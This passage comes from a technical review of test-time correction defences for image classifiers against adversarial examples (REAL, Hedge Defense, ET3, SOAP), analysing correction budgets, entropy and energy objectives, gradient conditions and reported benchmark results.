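It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, use it in a correction called REAL. It works as an addition to a self-supervised correction such as SOAP or the method of Mao and colleagues. If A(z) is the self-supervised loss, REAL minimises two scores one after the other:

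first J₁(z) = A(z) − β₁ H(z), then J₂(z) = A(z) + β₂ H(z).

The first stage makes the prediction less certain, which should move a confidently misclassified image back towards the decision boundary. The second makes the prediction more certain again, in the hope that the image ends up on the right side. Their weights are β₁ = 0.25(1 − h)² and β₂ = 0.25h², where h is the entropy of the current prediction as a share of its maximum. The first stage therefore has more weight when the prediction is confident, and the second when it is uncertain.

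In most versions, REAL first checks whether the image needs correcting. It leaves the image alone if both its self-supervised loss and its entropy are below the averages for clean images. Otherwise it runs the two stages for up to five rounds. It stops early if both values fall below those averages, or if the self-supervised loss falls below its average and the label has changed from the original.

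Entropy alone can't show which side of a boundary is the right one, because a confident mistake has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer. The self-supervised loss has to supply the direction. Ma and colleagues tested the parts separately on a CIFAR-10 network trained with SOAP's label-consistency task and no adversarial examples:

| Correction | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
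| None | 86.42% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Two entropy stages only | 44.70% | 23.54% | 29.73% |
| Label consistency only (SOAP) | 84.07% | 51.42% | 70.37% |
| Both | 84.16% | 54.44% | 62.28% |
| Both, with the stopping rules | 77.79% | 61.20% | 69.10% |
| Both, with the stopping rules and weights | 78.82% | 62.43% | 70.48% |

The entropy stages cut clean accuracy almost in half without the self-supervised loss. The complete method, which includes that loss, improves on SOAP by 11 points against PGD but by only 0.11 points against AutoAttack, and it loses about 5 points on clean images. Most of that loss in accuracy appeared when Ma and colleagues added the stopping rules. One of those rules treats a changed label as a sign of success, which is a mistake if the image was clean and already correctly classified. REAL takes 3.03 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.69 for SOAP.

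The attacks in the table target only the classifier, not the correction, which explains how SOAP can score higher against AutoAttack than against the weaker PGD. Croce and colleagues re-tested a range of test-time defences with more careful attacks and found that none significantly improved on a fixed network with no such defence.

### Are attacked images classified with confidence?

The first stage of REAL moves an image towards uncertainty, because Ma and colleagues report that attacked images are often misclassified with high confidence. For PGD examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, error rates were high even where the entropy was very low, while on clean images low entropy went with few errors. Wu and colleagues do the opposite in Hedge Defense and move the image away from uncertainty, citing earlier work in which attacked images usually get low-confidence predictions.

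Both observations can be correct, partly because attacks stop at different points. FAB and DeepFool, an older attack of the same kind, minimise the perturbation, so they end just past the decision boundary, where the two leading classes have almost equal probabilities. Square, the attack in AutoAttack that only queries the network, tends to stop at its first success. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. Wu and colleagues found that, on an ordinary network, random noise raised accuracy to 84% against FAB but left it at zero against PGD. Ma and colleagues likewise name DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack as exceptions, whose adversarial images have entropies closer to those of clean images.

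The outputs of an ordinary network change quickly as the image changes, so PGD can move an image far into a wrong class within the usual attack budget. Adversarial training makes the outputs change more slowly, and the same budget may barely be enough to move an image across the boundary. Wu and colleagues designed Hedge Defense for adversarially trained networks, while Ma and colleagues worked mostly with networks trained without adversarial examples.

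Hedge Defense tends to strengthen the mistake if an ordinary network is confidently wrong after a PGD attack. If FAB has moved an image just past the decision boundary of a robust network, REAL's first stage has little to correct, so its weight β₁ shrinks. The second stage then pushes the image away from the boundary, and whether the image ends up in the true class depends on the self-supervised loss.

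## How far the correction may move the input

Each of these scores gives the correction a direction, but the defender must also decide how far to move the input. If the correction is too small, an attacked image stays misclassified, and a correction that is too large can make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Both effects can be measured with the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit and is negative when the network misclassifies the image.

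Suppose the logits are roughly linear near the incoming image. Let m be the margin there and G the length of the margin's gradient. If the correction moves the image a distance d in a straight line, at an angle φ to that gradient, the new margin is about

m + d · G · cos φ.

To bring an attacked image back to its class, the correction must move it further than |m| / (G cos φ). With m = −1 and G = 0.5, a correction that follows the gradient exactly must move the image further than 2, and one that is 60 degrees off must move it further than 4. The defender can't calculate this distance, because the margin depends on the true label. Mirza and colleagues' two-class theorem for ET3 also requires a minimum budget, which grows as the margin becomes more negative.

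The formula doesn't include the length of the attack. An attack may use its whole budget and still end only just past the boundary, in which case a much shorter correction is enough.

If cos φ is negative, the correction lowers the margin. A clean image with a margin of 1 and the same G changes class if the correction moves it a distance of 2 directly against the gradient. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate over longer distances, where the gradients change and a third class may score highest. On an adversarially trained network, a long correction can even change what the image shows, as in the mild case of the lorikeet whose wing began to look like a toucan's.

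### Setting the budget

Hedge Defense normally limits the correction to the attacker's budget, and Mao and colleagues allow twice that. Under their rule, after an attack of 8/255 and a correction of 16/255, a pixel value can be up to 24/255 away from the original, or about 9% of the range. Both rules assume that the defender knows the attack budget, which is true in a benchmark, but real attackers don't disclose theirs.

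ET3 uses a fixed ℓ2 radius for each type of adversarially trained CLIP encoder, 5 for TeCoA and 4 for FARE. The same radius can lower clean accuracy more on one network than on another. When the energy includes only the benchmark's own classes, ET3 hardly changes the average clean accuracy of the four large encoders, but it lowers that of six smaller ones by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

SOAP tries a range of correction budgets for each image and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest self-supervised loss. Shi and colleagues found that the average loss of attacked images fell as the budget grew, then levelled off slightly above the true attack budget. The point where the loss levels off can therefore give a rough estimate of the size of an unknown attack. A slight overestimate improved accuracy, which they attribute to training on noisy images. This had taught the network to tolerate small disturbances,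 including those left by the correction.

A budget has no effect if the steps together are too short to reach it. Hedge Defense's 20 steps could cover ten times its usual budget, whereas SOAP's five steps can cover at most 20/255. Shi and colleagues found that a few large steps worked better than many small ones, and that small steps could leave the correction stuck in a local minimum near the attacked image. For ET3, Mirza and colleagues compared one large step with two smaller ones at the same radius, and average clean and robust accuracy over 14 datasets differed by less than a percentage point.

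### What a larger budget costs

Wu and colleagues tested Hedge Defense against the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, varying the attack and correction budgets separately. With the attack budget fixed at 8/255, Hedge Defense clearly improved robust accuracy at correction budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. They then fixed the correction budget at 8/255 and varied the attack budget up to 8/255. Stronger attacks caused more mistakes for the correction to repair, but the number of correct predictions that it made wrong stayed about the same.

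The number of predictions the correction breaks therefore depends mainly on the correction budget. The correction breaks predictions even if nobody attacks, and it helps little against a weak attack. Wu and colleagues didn't test attacks above 8/255 because these might destroy the content of the image, yet they tested corrections of 32/255. They checked visual similarity with SSIM, a score that equals 1 for identical images. Attacked and corrected images generally scored above 0.90 against the originals, but this doesn't establish how a correction of 32/255 changes an image.

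At the usual budget of 8/255, Hedge Defense lowered the clean accuracy of most of the 25 robust CIFAR-10 networks tested, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.80 points to a gain of 0.80. It lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.78% to 91.50%. Adding random noise within the same budget instead lowered that network's accuracy to 91.32%.

Mao and colleagues increased the correction budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Clean accuracy often fell as the budget grew, but their correction still balanced the two better than random noise did.

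Choosing the budget separately for each image doesn't stop the correction from reducing accuracy on clean images. With SOAP's label-consistency task, accuracy fell from 93.40% to 91.89% for the larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Shi and colleagues tested, and from 74.04% to 61.01% for the larger CIFAR-100 network. The self-supervised loss can evidently keep falling while classification gets worse.

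For ET3, Mirza and colleagues compared radii of 5 and 10 on two TeCoA encoders, doubling the step size along with the radius. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets when the energy uses the list of about 21,000 labels and attackers ignore the correction. Mirza and colleagues label the results shown here for radius 10 as single-step results. They are probably for radius 10, because they fit the paper's description of the larger radius and don't match its other single-step results.

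| Attack budget | Trained at 2/255: no correction | Radius 5 | Radius 10 | Trained at 4/255: no correction | Radius 5 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.42% | 58.33% | 55.34% | 55.69% | 54.71% | 53.52% |
| 2/255 | 44.89% | 52.62% | 51.24% | 43.71% | 49.79% | 50.15% |
| 4/255 | 27.66% | 39.94% | 40.72% | 32.85% | 41.41% | 42.75% |
| 6/255 | 13.54% | 26.24% | 28.74% | 22.22% | 31.66% | 33.65% |
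| 8/255 | 5.49% | 15.03% | 18.09% | 12.32% | 21.65% | 24.57% |
| 10/255 | 2.31% | 9.31% | 12.50% | 5.86% | 13.53% | 16.84% |

The larger radius helps most against strong attacks. Against the weakest attack, it does worse than the smaller radius on the encoder trained at 2/255. It also lowers clean accuracy by a further 3.0 points on that encoder and 1.2 points on the other.

Whether a radius of 10 is better than 5 depends on how many images are attacked. Suppose a share p of them carry attacks of 4/255 and the rest are clean. For the encoder trained at 2/255, raising the radius from 5 to 10 gains 0.78 points on attacked images and loses 2.99 on clean ones, so it helps overall only if 0.78p exceeds 2.99(1 − p), or p is above 79%. For the encoder trained at 4/255, the threshold is 47%. Using radius 5 instead of no correction is much easier to justify. For the encoder trained at 2/255, it helps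 overall once about 20% of images are attacked, and this threshold falls below 2% if the energy includes only the benchmark's own classes.

The gains from radius 10 under the strongest attack are also overstated, because a large part of them comes from PCAM, a dataset of tissue images with only two classes. Both encoders score about 50% on its clean images, no better than guessing, so a higher score on it under attack is little evidence of better recognition. Without PCAM, the advantage of radius 10 over radius 5 at 10/255 drops from 3.2 to 1.8 points for one encoder and from 3.3 to 2.2 for the other.

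The loss of clean accuracy also varies between datasets. With the encoder trained at 2/255, ImageNet accuracy falls from 80.11% without correction to 77.79% at radius 5 and 75.79% at radius 10. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify a car's model, it falls from 50.08% to 40.74% and then 31.75%. Part of this loss comes from the long label list, since accuracy at radius 5 is 46.33% with the dataset's own classes.

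### Comparing an ℓ2 radius with an ℓ∞ budget

A radius of 5 sounds enormous next to an attack budget of 4/255, but the two are in different norms. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Attack budgets written as fractions of 255 imply a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, an attacker who changes every value by 4/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1.

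ET3's radius of 5 is shorter than this distance, so the correction couldn't return such an image to its starting point even if the defender knew the right direction. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 5 changes each value by only about 3.3/255. But neither budget is simply larger than the other, because the correction could instead change 25 values all the way from 0 to 1, while the attacker can't change any value by more than 4/255.

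On small images, the comparison is less favourable to ET3. Mirza and colleagues evaluated CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at their native size of 32 by 32 pixels, where an attack of 4/255 moves an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.87. If ET3 also makes its correction at that size, a radius of 5 is nearly six times that distance and would allow the correction to change every value by about 23/255.

### Whether the defender may move further than the attacker

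Mirza and colleagues argue that the two budgets don't have to match. In their view, the correction is meant to strengthen the features of the true class, and its radius is set to protect clean accuracy. They contrast this with purification by a separate generative model, which has to keep the image faithful to avoid adding new artefacts. They judge ET3's changes by their effect on clean accuracy, not by how the corrected image looks.

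This answer is reasonable for a plain classifier. The attacker's limit preserves the image's true label, but the defender's prediction counts as correct only if it matches the original image's label, so a correction that turned cats into dogs would lower the defender's score.

Clean accuracy is a weaker safeguard when the corrected image is used for more than classification. For example, someone may ask LLaVA about a small detail that doesn't affect the class label. Mirza and colleagues therefore also measured LLaVA's captions and answers on clean images. ET3 left the average score unchanged or raised it by up to 0.7 points with the four adversarially trained encoders, but lowered it by 2.3 points with the ordinary CLIP encoder.

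They also tested ET3 with the attacker's exact limits, allowing it to change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The test used the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255, the benchmark's own classes and attackers who ignored the correction:

| Correction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.69% | 32.85% |
| ET3, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 55.78% | 39.41% |
| ET3, ℓ2 radius of 5 | 56.09% | 40.93% |

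With the matched budget, ET3 adds 6.56 points instead of its usual 8.08, so most of the gain doesn't depend on changing any pixel value more than the attacker could. The difference is larger on the small images, where the usual radius gives ET3 the most extra room. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 51.3% with the matched budget and 56.4% with the usual one, while on ImageNet it is 52.0% and 53.0%. STL-10 also has small images, but its accuracy is higher with the matched budget, at 82.2% compared with 80.8%. Each figure comes from only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

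A defender can also have an unfair advantage by knowing the attack budget. Setting the correction budget to equal or double the attack budget tunes the defence to each test, which wouldn't be possible in deployment. ET3 avoids this problem in the table of attack strengths. It keeps its radius at 5 while the attack budget grows from 2/255 to 10/255, and it improves robust accuracy at every strength.

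### When no distance is enough

Better calibration can't fix a correction that points the wrong way. A one-dimensional model from Wu and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose images lie on a line, with class A to the right of 0 and class B to the left, but the network places the boundary at 3. An attacker who can move an image by 8 shifts a class A image from 10 to 2, where the network labels it B. The correction moves it to the right, and any distance above 1 restores the correct label.

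If the attacker moves an image of class A from 5 to −3, the same rule moves it further left, because the steepness of the two class scores is reversed to the left of 0. No budget brings it back to the correct class, and a larger one takes it further away.

Shi and colleagues provide a way to estimate how often this kind of failure happens in practice. Besides the budget that SOAP chooses from the self-supervised loss, they report accuracy with the best budget for each image, which someone could find only by knowing the true label. The images that remain wrong even then are beyond the reach of calibration. These are their CIFAR-10 results against PGD at 8/255, for networks trained without adversarial examples:

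| Network and self-supervised task | No correction | Budget chosen by SOAP | Best budget for each image | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rotation | 0.47% | 38.53% | 39.40% | 60.60% |
| ResNet-18, label consistency | 0.15% | 51.42% | 62.29% | 37.71% |
| Wide-ResNet-28, rotation | 8.52% | 51.90% | 52.61% | 47.39% |
| Wide-ResNet-28, label consistency | 3.55% | 53.58% | 63.10% | 36.90% |

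Perfect calibration would add less than one point with rotation and about 10 with label consistency, where more than a third of the images would still be wrong. Even this measure favours the correction, because it counts an image as correct if any of the budgets happens to produce the right label. By the same measure, the smaller network with label consistency scores 94.06% on clean images, against 86.36% with no correction.

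In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, distance was clearly not the obstacle. They took 8,492 CIFAR-10 test images that the TRADES network classified correctly and attacked them with PGD, which changed the predictions for 2,908. They then ran PGD again on those 2,908 images, moving each one away from its new, wrong label. All but 19 changed label again, and 1,928 of them, about 66%, returned to the correct class. But the same treatment also changed the label of 2,551 of the 5,584 images whose labels the first attack had not changed. A defender who treated every image this way, without knowing which predictions were wrong, would therefore lose more correct predictions than they restored.

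## Why the correction needs a network with some robustness

A correction that points the wrong way doesn't help, whatever its budget, and its direction depends on how the network's scores change near the attacked image. Wu and colleagues worked out when Hedge Defense's correction points back towards the true class, and Mirza and colleagues did the same for ET3. Both analyses used simplified two-class settings, and the conditions they found look like opposites.

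### A one-dimensional model of Hedge Defense

In the one-dimensional model from Wu and colleagues, where class A lies to the right of 0 and class B to the left, an image at position x has the scores

f_A(x) = k_t x and f_B(x) = −k_f x, for x > 0,

f_A(x) = k_f x and f_B(x) = −k_t x, for x < 0.

On either side of 0, the true class's score has a slope of size k_t and the false class's score has a slope of size k_f, where k_f is much larger than k_t. The trained network's only error is that its score for A is too low by the constant ζ(k_t + k_f), which moves the decision boundary from 0 to ζ.

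With ζ = 3, this gives the earlier example in which an attack moves a class A image from 10 to 2 and the correction moves it back to the right. The slopes determine the direction of the correction. If k_t = 1 and k_f = 10, A's score at 2 is −31 and B's is −20. The correction lowers the sum of the two scores, and a move of 1 to the right lowers it by 9, because A's score rises by 1 and B's falls by 10.

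With the slopes exchanged, so that k_t = 10 and k_f = 1, the network's boundary is still at 3 and it still classifies the image at 2 as B, but the sum rises to the right. The correction therefore moves the image left, further from the boundary it needs to cross.

The correction works in the first case because the label changes at 3, while the slopes change at 0, the true boundary. Between 0 and 3, the network gives the wrong label, but its slopes still follow the pattern for the right one. Wu and colleagues assume this behaviour, since their network's error shifts a score by a constant without changing its slope. They also exclude images closer to 0 than the attack budget, which an attacker could move past the true boundary. The result is proved within these limits, but the proof doesn't show that a trained image classifier makes errors of this kind.

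### The theorem behind ET3

Mirza and colleagues allow images of any dimension. Let f_t and f_f be the logits of the true and false class, g_t and g_f their gradients with respect to the image, and p_t and p_f the probabilities. The logit margin is r = f_t − f_f. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Both logits are exactly linear within a distance ε of the incoming image.
2. The correction budget satisfies ε > −2r/‖g_t‖.
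3. The true class has the larger probability-weighted gradient: p_t‖g_t‖ > C · p_f‖g_f‖, for some C that is larger than both 1 and exp(|r|) · ε‖g_t‖ / (ε‖g_t‖ + 2r).

A single energy step of a suitable size then stays within the budget and gives the true class the higher logit.

Linearity ensures that the gradients at the starting point describe the whole step. The second condition asks for twice the distance that would close the gap if the correction moved straight along g_t and the false logit stayed still. The third comes from the change in the margin. ET3's step is α(p_t g_t + p_f g_f), so the margin changes by

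α [ p_t‖g_t‖² − p_f‖g_f‖² + (p_f − p_t)⟨g_t, g_f⟩ ].

The first term is the true class's gain from its own gradient, and the second is the false class's gain from its own gradient. The third depends on the angle between the two gradients. Because the theorem has to hold for every angle, it requires a large advantage for the true class.

The step size in the theorem depends on the true label, which the defender doesn't know. But the defender can use the whole budget, because under the theorem's conditions the margin of a misclassified image rises in proportion to the distance moved. Several smaller steps also work, because each one raises the true class's probability and makes the next step's direction more favourable.

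Mirza and colleagues say that the theorem covers correctly classified images too. Their proof is sound only for misclassified images, because one of its inequalities requires the false class to have the higher logit. For a counterexample, suppose the true logit is 0.1 + x, the false logit is 1.09x, and the correction budget is 2. The network correctly classifies an image at x = 0, and all three of the theorem's conditions hold, with weighted gradients of 0.525 and 0.518 (a ratio of 1.014) and a C that has to exceed only 1.005. The theorem's step moves the image to about x = 2, where the true logit is 2.10 and the false logit is 2.18, so the network misclassifies it.

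### Two classes, worked through

Suppose an attacked image has a logit of 1.0 for the true class and 1.4 for the false one, so the margin is −0.4. The probabilities are about 0.40 and 0.60. Let the gradients be at right angles, with length 3 for the true class and 1 for the false class.

The energy step points along 0.40g_t + 0.60g_f. Its two parts have lengths 1.20 and 0.60, which combine to 1.34. Moving a distance ε in this direction raises the true logit by 0.40 × 9/1.34 ≈ 2.69 per unit and the false logit by 0.60 × 1/1.34 ≈ 0.45 per unit. The new margin is therefore about

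−0.4 + 2.24ε,

and any budget above 0.18 repairs the error. The shortest possible repair, straight along the margin's own gradient, would take 0.13. The energy step is about 45 degrees off that direction.

The theorem requires a much larger budget. Its second condition holds only above 0.27, and all the conditions hold together only above about 1.03. Between 0.18 and 1.03, the correction works in this example, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

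If the two lengths are swapped, the same calculation gives a margin of about −0.4 − 2.71ε. The correction then makes the error worse, and increasingly so as the budget grows.

How long the true class's gradient must be depends on how wrong the network is and on the angle between that gradient and the false class's. If the two point the same way, the true class's gradient only needs to be longer. If they are at right angles, it must be more than exp(|r|/2) times as long, and if they point in opposite directions, more than exp(|r|) times as long. The theorem's guarantee needs a ratio above exp(2|r|), even with an unlimited budget.

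| Margin | False class's probability | Ratio needed at right angles | Ratio needed in opposite directions | Ratio needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 59.9% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| −2 | 88.1% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| −5 | 99.3% | 12 | 148 | 22,000 |
| −10 | 99.995% | 148 | 22,000 | 485 million |

In practice, then, the guarantee applies to narrow errors. If a network is wrong by a margin of 5, its true-class gradient would have to be 22,000 times as long as its false-class gradient for the guarantee to hold.

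### Can both slope conditions be right?

Wu and colleagues' model requires the true class to have the smaller slope, while ET3's theorem requires it to have the larger slope after weighting by probability. The table uses the worked example to compare three corrections by how much each changes the margin per unit of ℓ2 distance.

| Correction | True gradient 3, false gradient 1 | True gradient 1, false gradient 3 |
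|---|---|---|
| Lower the energy (ET3) | +2.24 | −2.71 |
| Lower the sum of the logits (the one-dimensional model) | −2.53 | +2.53 |
| Raise the sum of the two losses (Hedge Defense with softmax) | −3.16 | −3.16 |

The first two corrections differ in both columns. ET3 raises every logit and the one-dimensional model lowers every score, so if the two probabilities are equal, the steps point in exactly opposite directions. On a two-class problem of this kind, the two corrections cannot both help the same image.

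The third row is Hedge Defense as Wu and colleagues run it. It fails either way, because with two classes it always favours the class that is ahead. It can do better with more classes, because it weights each logit gradient by pₖ − 1/K, where pₖ is ET3's weight. The one-dimensional model meant to explain Hedge Defense keeps only the −1/K. For any class with a probability above 1/K, the full weight is positive, so a step pushes the input along that class's logit gradient, as ET3 does. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, this applies to every class with a probability above 0.1%. When two classes are both likely, Hedge Defense is therefore closer to ET3 than to the one-dimensional model.

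There remains the measurement that Wu and colleagues made on a TRADES network, where the false class usually had the steeper slope if the correction repaired an error. They measured the slopes of the losses, whereas ET3's theorem is about the logits, and the two can differ. The gradient of class k's loss is ḡ − gₖ, where ḡ = Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ is ET3's direction. The false class's loss is steeper than the true one's if ‖ḡ − g_f‖ > ‖ḡ − g_t‖. Squaring and rearranging gives

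2⟨ḡ, g_t − g_f⟩ > ‖g_t‖² − ‖g_f‖².

The left side is twice the rate at which an energy step raises the margin. So a small energy step raises the margin if the false class has the steeper loss and the true class's logit gradient is at least as long as the false class's.

The two conditions can both hold, but only with three or more classes. With two classes, the false class's loss is always the flatter one on a misclassified image. Whether both conditions often hold on real networks is an open question. Wu and colleagues measured the loss slopes on a CIFAR-10 network, and Mirza and colleagues measured weighted logit gradients on an ImageNet network.

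### Confident errors on ordinary networks

On an ordinary network, whose outputs change quickly, PGD usually produces errors with margins far below those in the top rows of the table. Once the false class is well ahead, the cross-entropy loss is almost exactly −r, where r is the margin, so every further drop in the margin raises the loss by the same amount and nothing in the loss stops PGD near the boundary.

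At a margin of −10, the energy step gives the true class's gradient a weight about 22,000 times smaller than the false class's. In the worked example, where the gradients have lengths of 3 and 1, the step therefore follows the false class's gradient almost entirely, and the margin falls by about 1 for every unit the correction moves the image. The same gradients repaired the error at a margin of −0.4. With these lengths, the correction switches from raising the margin to lowering it once the margin is below −2.2.

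The energy shows the same problem. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues attacked three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of different depths with PGD and found that the average energy fell steeply as the number of steps increased, though less on the deeper networks. Beadini and Masi, in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (2023), had already found this fall in energy on a small ordinary network, where it continued after accuracy had reached zero.

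The gap was large enough to detect attacks. Beadini and Masi marked an image as attacked if its energy was below a threshold, with no other training. On CIFAR-10, this caught 98.38% of PGD examples at 8/255 and wrongly flagged 1.62% of clean images. On such a network, an energy correction starts below the energy of nearly every clean image and lowers the energy further. It can't restore the original image, because that would require raising the energy. It might reach another low-energy point in the true class, but the energy doesn't favour that class.

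Low energy reveals little about the class, as an experiment by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues illustrates. One of their attacks on an ordinary network used no label and instead maximised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original prediction and the new one. The energy fell about as far as with PGD, yet accuracy was still 30%. For some images, the attack increased the true class's logit and made the network more confident in the correct answer.

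*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) appears to report the opposite. It places attacked images in regions of high energy before adversarial training, on the reasoning that they lie near or beyond the edge of the data. Part of the disagreement may come from how far the attack goes. Suppose a clean image has logits of 10 and 0, and so an energy of −10. An attack that just reaches the boundary, with logits of 5 and 5, raises the energy to −5.7. If the attack continues until the logits are 0 and 30, the energy falls to −30. This fits the finding by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues that FAB, which stops near the boundary, raises the energy on an ordinary network.

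A defender might then think of raising the energy on ordinary networks, to undo what PGD has done. An attacker can easily prevent this. Beadini and Masi built a version of PGD that maximises

L(x, y) + λE(x),

with λ set to 1.2. Since L(x, y) = −f_y(x) − E(x), this equals −f_y(x) + 0.2E(x), so the attack lowers the true logit and slightly favours high energy. The energies of attacked and clean images then largely overlapped, and accuracy still fell to zero, only a little more slowly. On an ordinary network, the attacker can choose whether an attacked image has unusually low energy or a normal one.

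### How far the gradients can be trusted

Even a favourable gradient is of limited use if it changes before the step ends. Mirza and colleagues assume local linearity, relying on Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024). *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* distinguishes three distances from an image. Very close to the image, a network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) is exactly linear. Far away, it is highly non-linear. Attacks and corrections operate at a distance in between, roughly as far as the nearest adversarial example.

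Melamed and colleagues measured linearity at this distance on two robust networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They moved each test image in a hundred small steps to a perturbation within the usual attack budget and computed

‖∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x₀)‖,

where N is the network, x₀ the clean image and v the perturbation so far. The ratio stayed very small in random directions. In an adversarial direction it changed little from one step to the next, but the small changes added up to a larger one. When they compared the logits along an attack with a straight-line prediction from the clean image, the two were close, though not identical.

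Their attack, MALT, offers some indirect support. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT chooses its targets by dividing each class's logit gap by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. If the network is linear, the result is the distance to the boundary. On nine robust networks, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on most of the networks it found additional adversarial examples, including one for a class with the 52nd-highest logit. Gradient lengths at the clean image are evidently useful for predicting how the network behaves at the distance of an attack.

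The evidence is weaker for ordinary networks. Melamed and colleagues note that attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one, which suggests that standard classifiers aren't entirely linear over this distance, since the first gradient would otherwise be enough. But they also prove near-linearity without adversarial training for two-layer networks with smooth activations and a fixed second layer, trained on data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. When an image moves off that subspace, the off-subspace part of the gradient changes little relative to its length, provided the dimension is high. They leave open whether near-linearity causes robustness or results from it.

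The measurements also started at clean images and moved outwards, whereas ET3's correction starts at an attacked image, so the measurements don't directly test the linearity that ET3 relies on. Poor linearity is therefore a plausible reason for the correction to fail on ordinary networks, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the problem of confident errors.

### What adversarial training changes

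The clearest benefit of adversarial training is smaller errors. An attack with the same budget ends closer to the decision boundary, so the true class keeps enough probability for its gradient to have a useful weight in the energy step. An attack much stronger than those used in training can still make the network confidently wrong.

Adversarial training also narrows the energy gap between clean and attacked images. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues measured this on eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 49.25% to 70.69%. They also found that the gap varied less between images as robustness rose. *Your Classifier Can Do More* also finds that attacked images are close to clean ones in energy after adversarial training.

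The narrower gap isn't permanent. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues tracked the energies of training images during standard adversarial training. Clean and attacked images had comparable energies at first, but these moved sharply apart late in training. At the same time, the error on attacked test images began to rise, a problem known as robust overfitting. Training with TRADES kept the energy difference almost constant. An energy correction may therefore work poorly on a network trained for too long, although nobody seems to have tested this.

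If a clean image and its attacked version have similar energies, the energy difference doesn't prevent a correction from one to the other, but it doesn't determine the direction of the correction either. ET3 depends on the gradients of the separate logits for that. Mirza and colleagues explain that if the true class's logit has the longer gradient, g_t, the attacker gains most by lowering that logit, and so moves the input against g_t. The energy step moves the input along g_t and undoes much of the attack.

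Their evidence for the longer gradient comes from one robust ImageNet classifier. They attacked 1,000 random images with the version of PGD used in AutoAttack. For each clean and attacked image, they divided the true class's probability-weighted gradient length by that of the class the attack produced, then compared this ratio with the margin after ET3. Many images had ratios far above 1. Most images with a ratio above 1 were on the correct side of the boundary after the correction, and higher ratios went with larger margins.

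This is unsurprising for clean images, where the true class usually has most of the probability, but it is informative for successfully attacked images, where the true class's gradient must be long enough to make up for a lower probability. Still, a ratio of 1 does not meet the theorem's condition, which requires more than exp(|r|) for a misclassified image. Mirza and colleagues also do not report this measurement for an ordinary network, so the claim that ordinary networks lack the longer gradient is inferred from how the correction performs on them.

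The assumptions provably hold for some networks. In one example, the data form clusters in d dimensions whose centres are almost at right angles, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A two-layer ReLU network has one unit per cluster, with weights 4μ/d and bias −2, where μ is the cluster's centre. Near a given cluster, with high probability, only that cluster's unit is active. The false class's gradient is then zero, the network is linear up to a distance of √d/8, and the energy step points along μ.

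But the same facts mean that the network already classifies every input within that distance correctly, so the correction has no errors to fix there. If a stronger attack switches the unit off and no other unit of the true class is active, the true class's gradient becomes zero and the energy step can't raise its logit. The example therefore shows that the conditions are consistent, but not how a correction recovers images that a robust network gets wrong.

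The objective of adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the true class has the longer gradient either. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument, that adding one function to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, also applies to adversarial training with cross-entropy, because both the attack and the training loss depend only on those probabilities. In the worked example, subtracting ⟨g_t + g_f, x⟩ from both logits changes the true class's gradient to −g_f, with length 1, and the false class's to −g_t, with length 3. The network's probabilities, predictions and robustness to attack stay the same. But if the constants keep the logits at 1.0 and 1.4 for the image in question, an energy step now changes the image's margin by −2.71 per unit instead of +2.24.

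The correction can therefore work on a single image even if the network has no robustness, and some robustness doesn't guarantee that it will work for a network as a whole. Adversarially trained networks seem to end up with logits that suit the correction, but the theory doesn't yet explain why. A defender with labelled images can test a particular network by attacking the images and checking whether the energy step raises their margins.

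## Measured gains on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Running the same correction on both kinds of network shows the difference between them. In 2021, Wu and colleagues tested Hedge Defense on 25 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and one ordinary one. They ran nine attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on each base classifier alone, so the attacks did not account for the correction. They then classified every attacked image three times: unchanged, with random noise of up to 8/255 added to each value, and after Hedge Defense with the same budget.

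The noise serves as a control because Hedge Defense also begins with a random move, and almost any change to an image might disturb a finely tuned attack. Only the improvement beyond what noise achieves can be credited to the correction's computed direction. In the rows for all nine attacks, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all nine.

| Network | Attack | No correction | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
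|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | AutoAttack | 0.00% | 1.20% | 1.25% |
| Ordinary | All nine | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| TRADES | PGD | 55.83% | 56.03% | 58.99% |
| TRADES | AutoAttack | 53.09% | 54.51% | 61.28% |
| TRADES | All nine | 53.06% | 53.02% | 56.21% |
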